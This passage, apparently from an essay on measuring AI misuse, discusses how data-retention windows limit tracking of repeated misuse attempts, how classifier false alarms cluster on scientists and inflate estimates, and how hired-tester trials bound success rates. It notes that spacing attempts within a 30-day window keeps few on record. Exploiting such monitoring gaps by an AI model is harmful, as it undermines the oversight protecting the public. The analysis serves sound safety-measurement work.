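Privacy concerns limit how long a company can track a user. Longer records make slow misuse easier to notice, but they also expose far more innocent people to surveillance and leaks. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must agree to 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5. A person who made two attempts at misuse a week would have only eight or nine on record at any time, unless the company kept flagged conversations for longer. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, and its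 safety notes about earlier conversations expire after a limited time.

Intent is the hardest to establish. The three-alarm rule worked well in the example because false alarms were random, but in practice they concentrate on people with unusual jobs or interests. Suppose 1,000 of the million ordinary users are scientists whose requests set off the filter 30% of the time. They account for 3,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and about 620 of them will reach three alarms. The company then has about 720 people to review, only one in seven of whom intends harm. If it counted them all as determined users, its estimate of that group would be seven times too high, and its rate per person would mostly reflect how it treats scientists.

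OpenAI compares detecting misuse to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company can ask flagged users what they are working on, but a determined user can lie.

Tests with hired people avoid all three obstacles, because the developer knows who the testers are, has their consent to record everything, and has told them what to attempt. A developer could give 100 testers the same harmful goal and amount of time, enforce its usual bans, and report how many succeed. The GAO tests did this on a very small scale. If none of the 100 succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate for similar people. To turn that rate into an expected number of successes, the developer would still need to estimate how many determined users it has and how their skill compares with the testers'.
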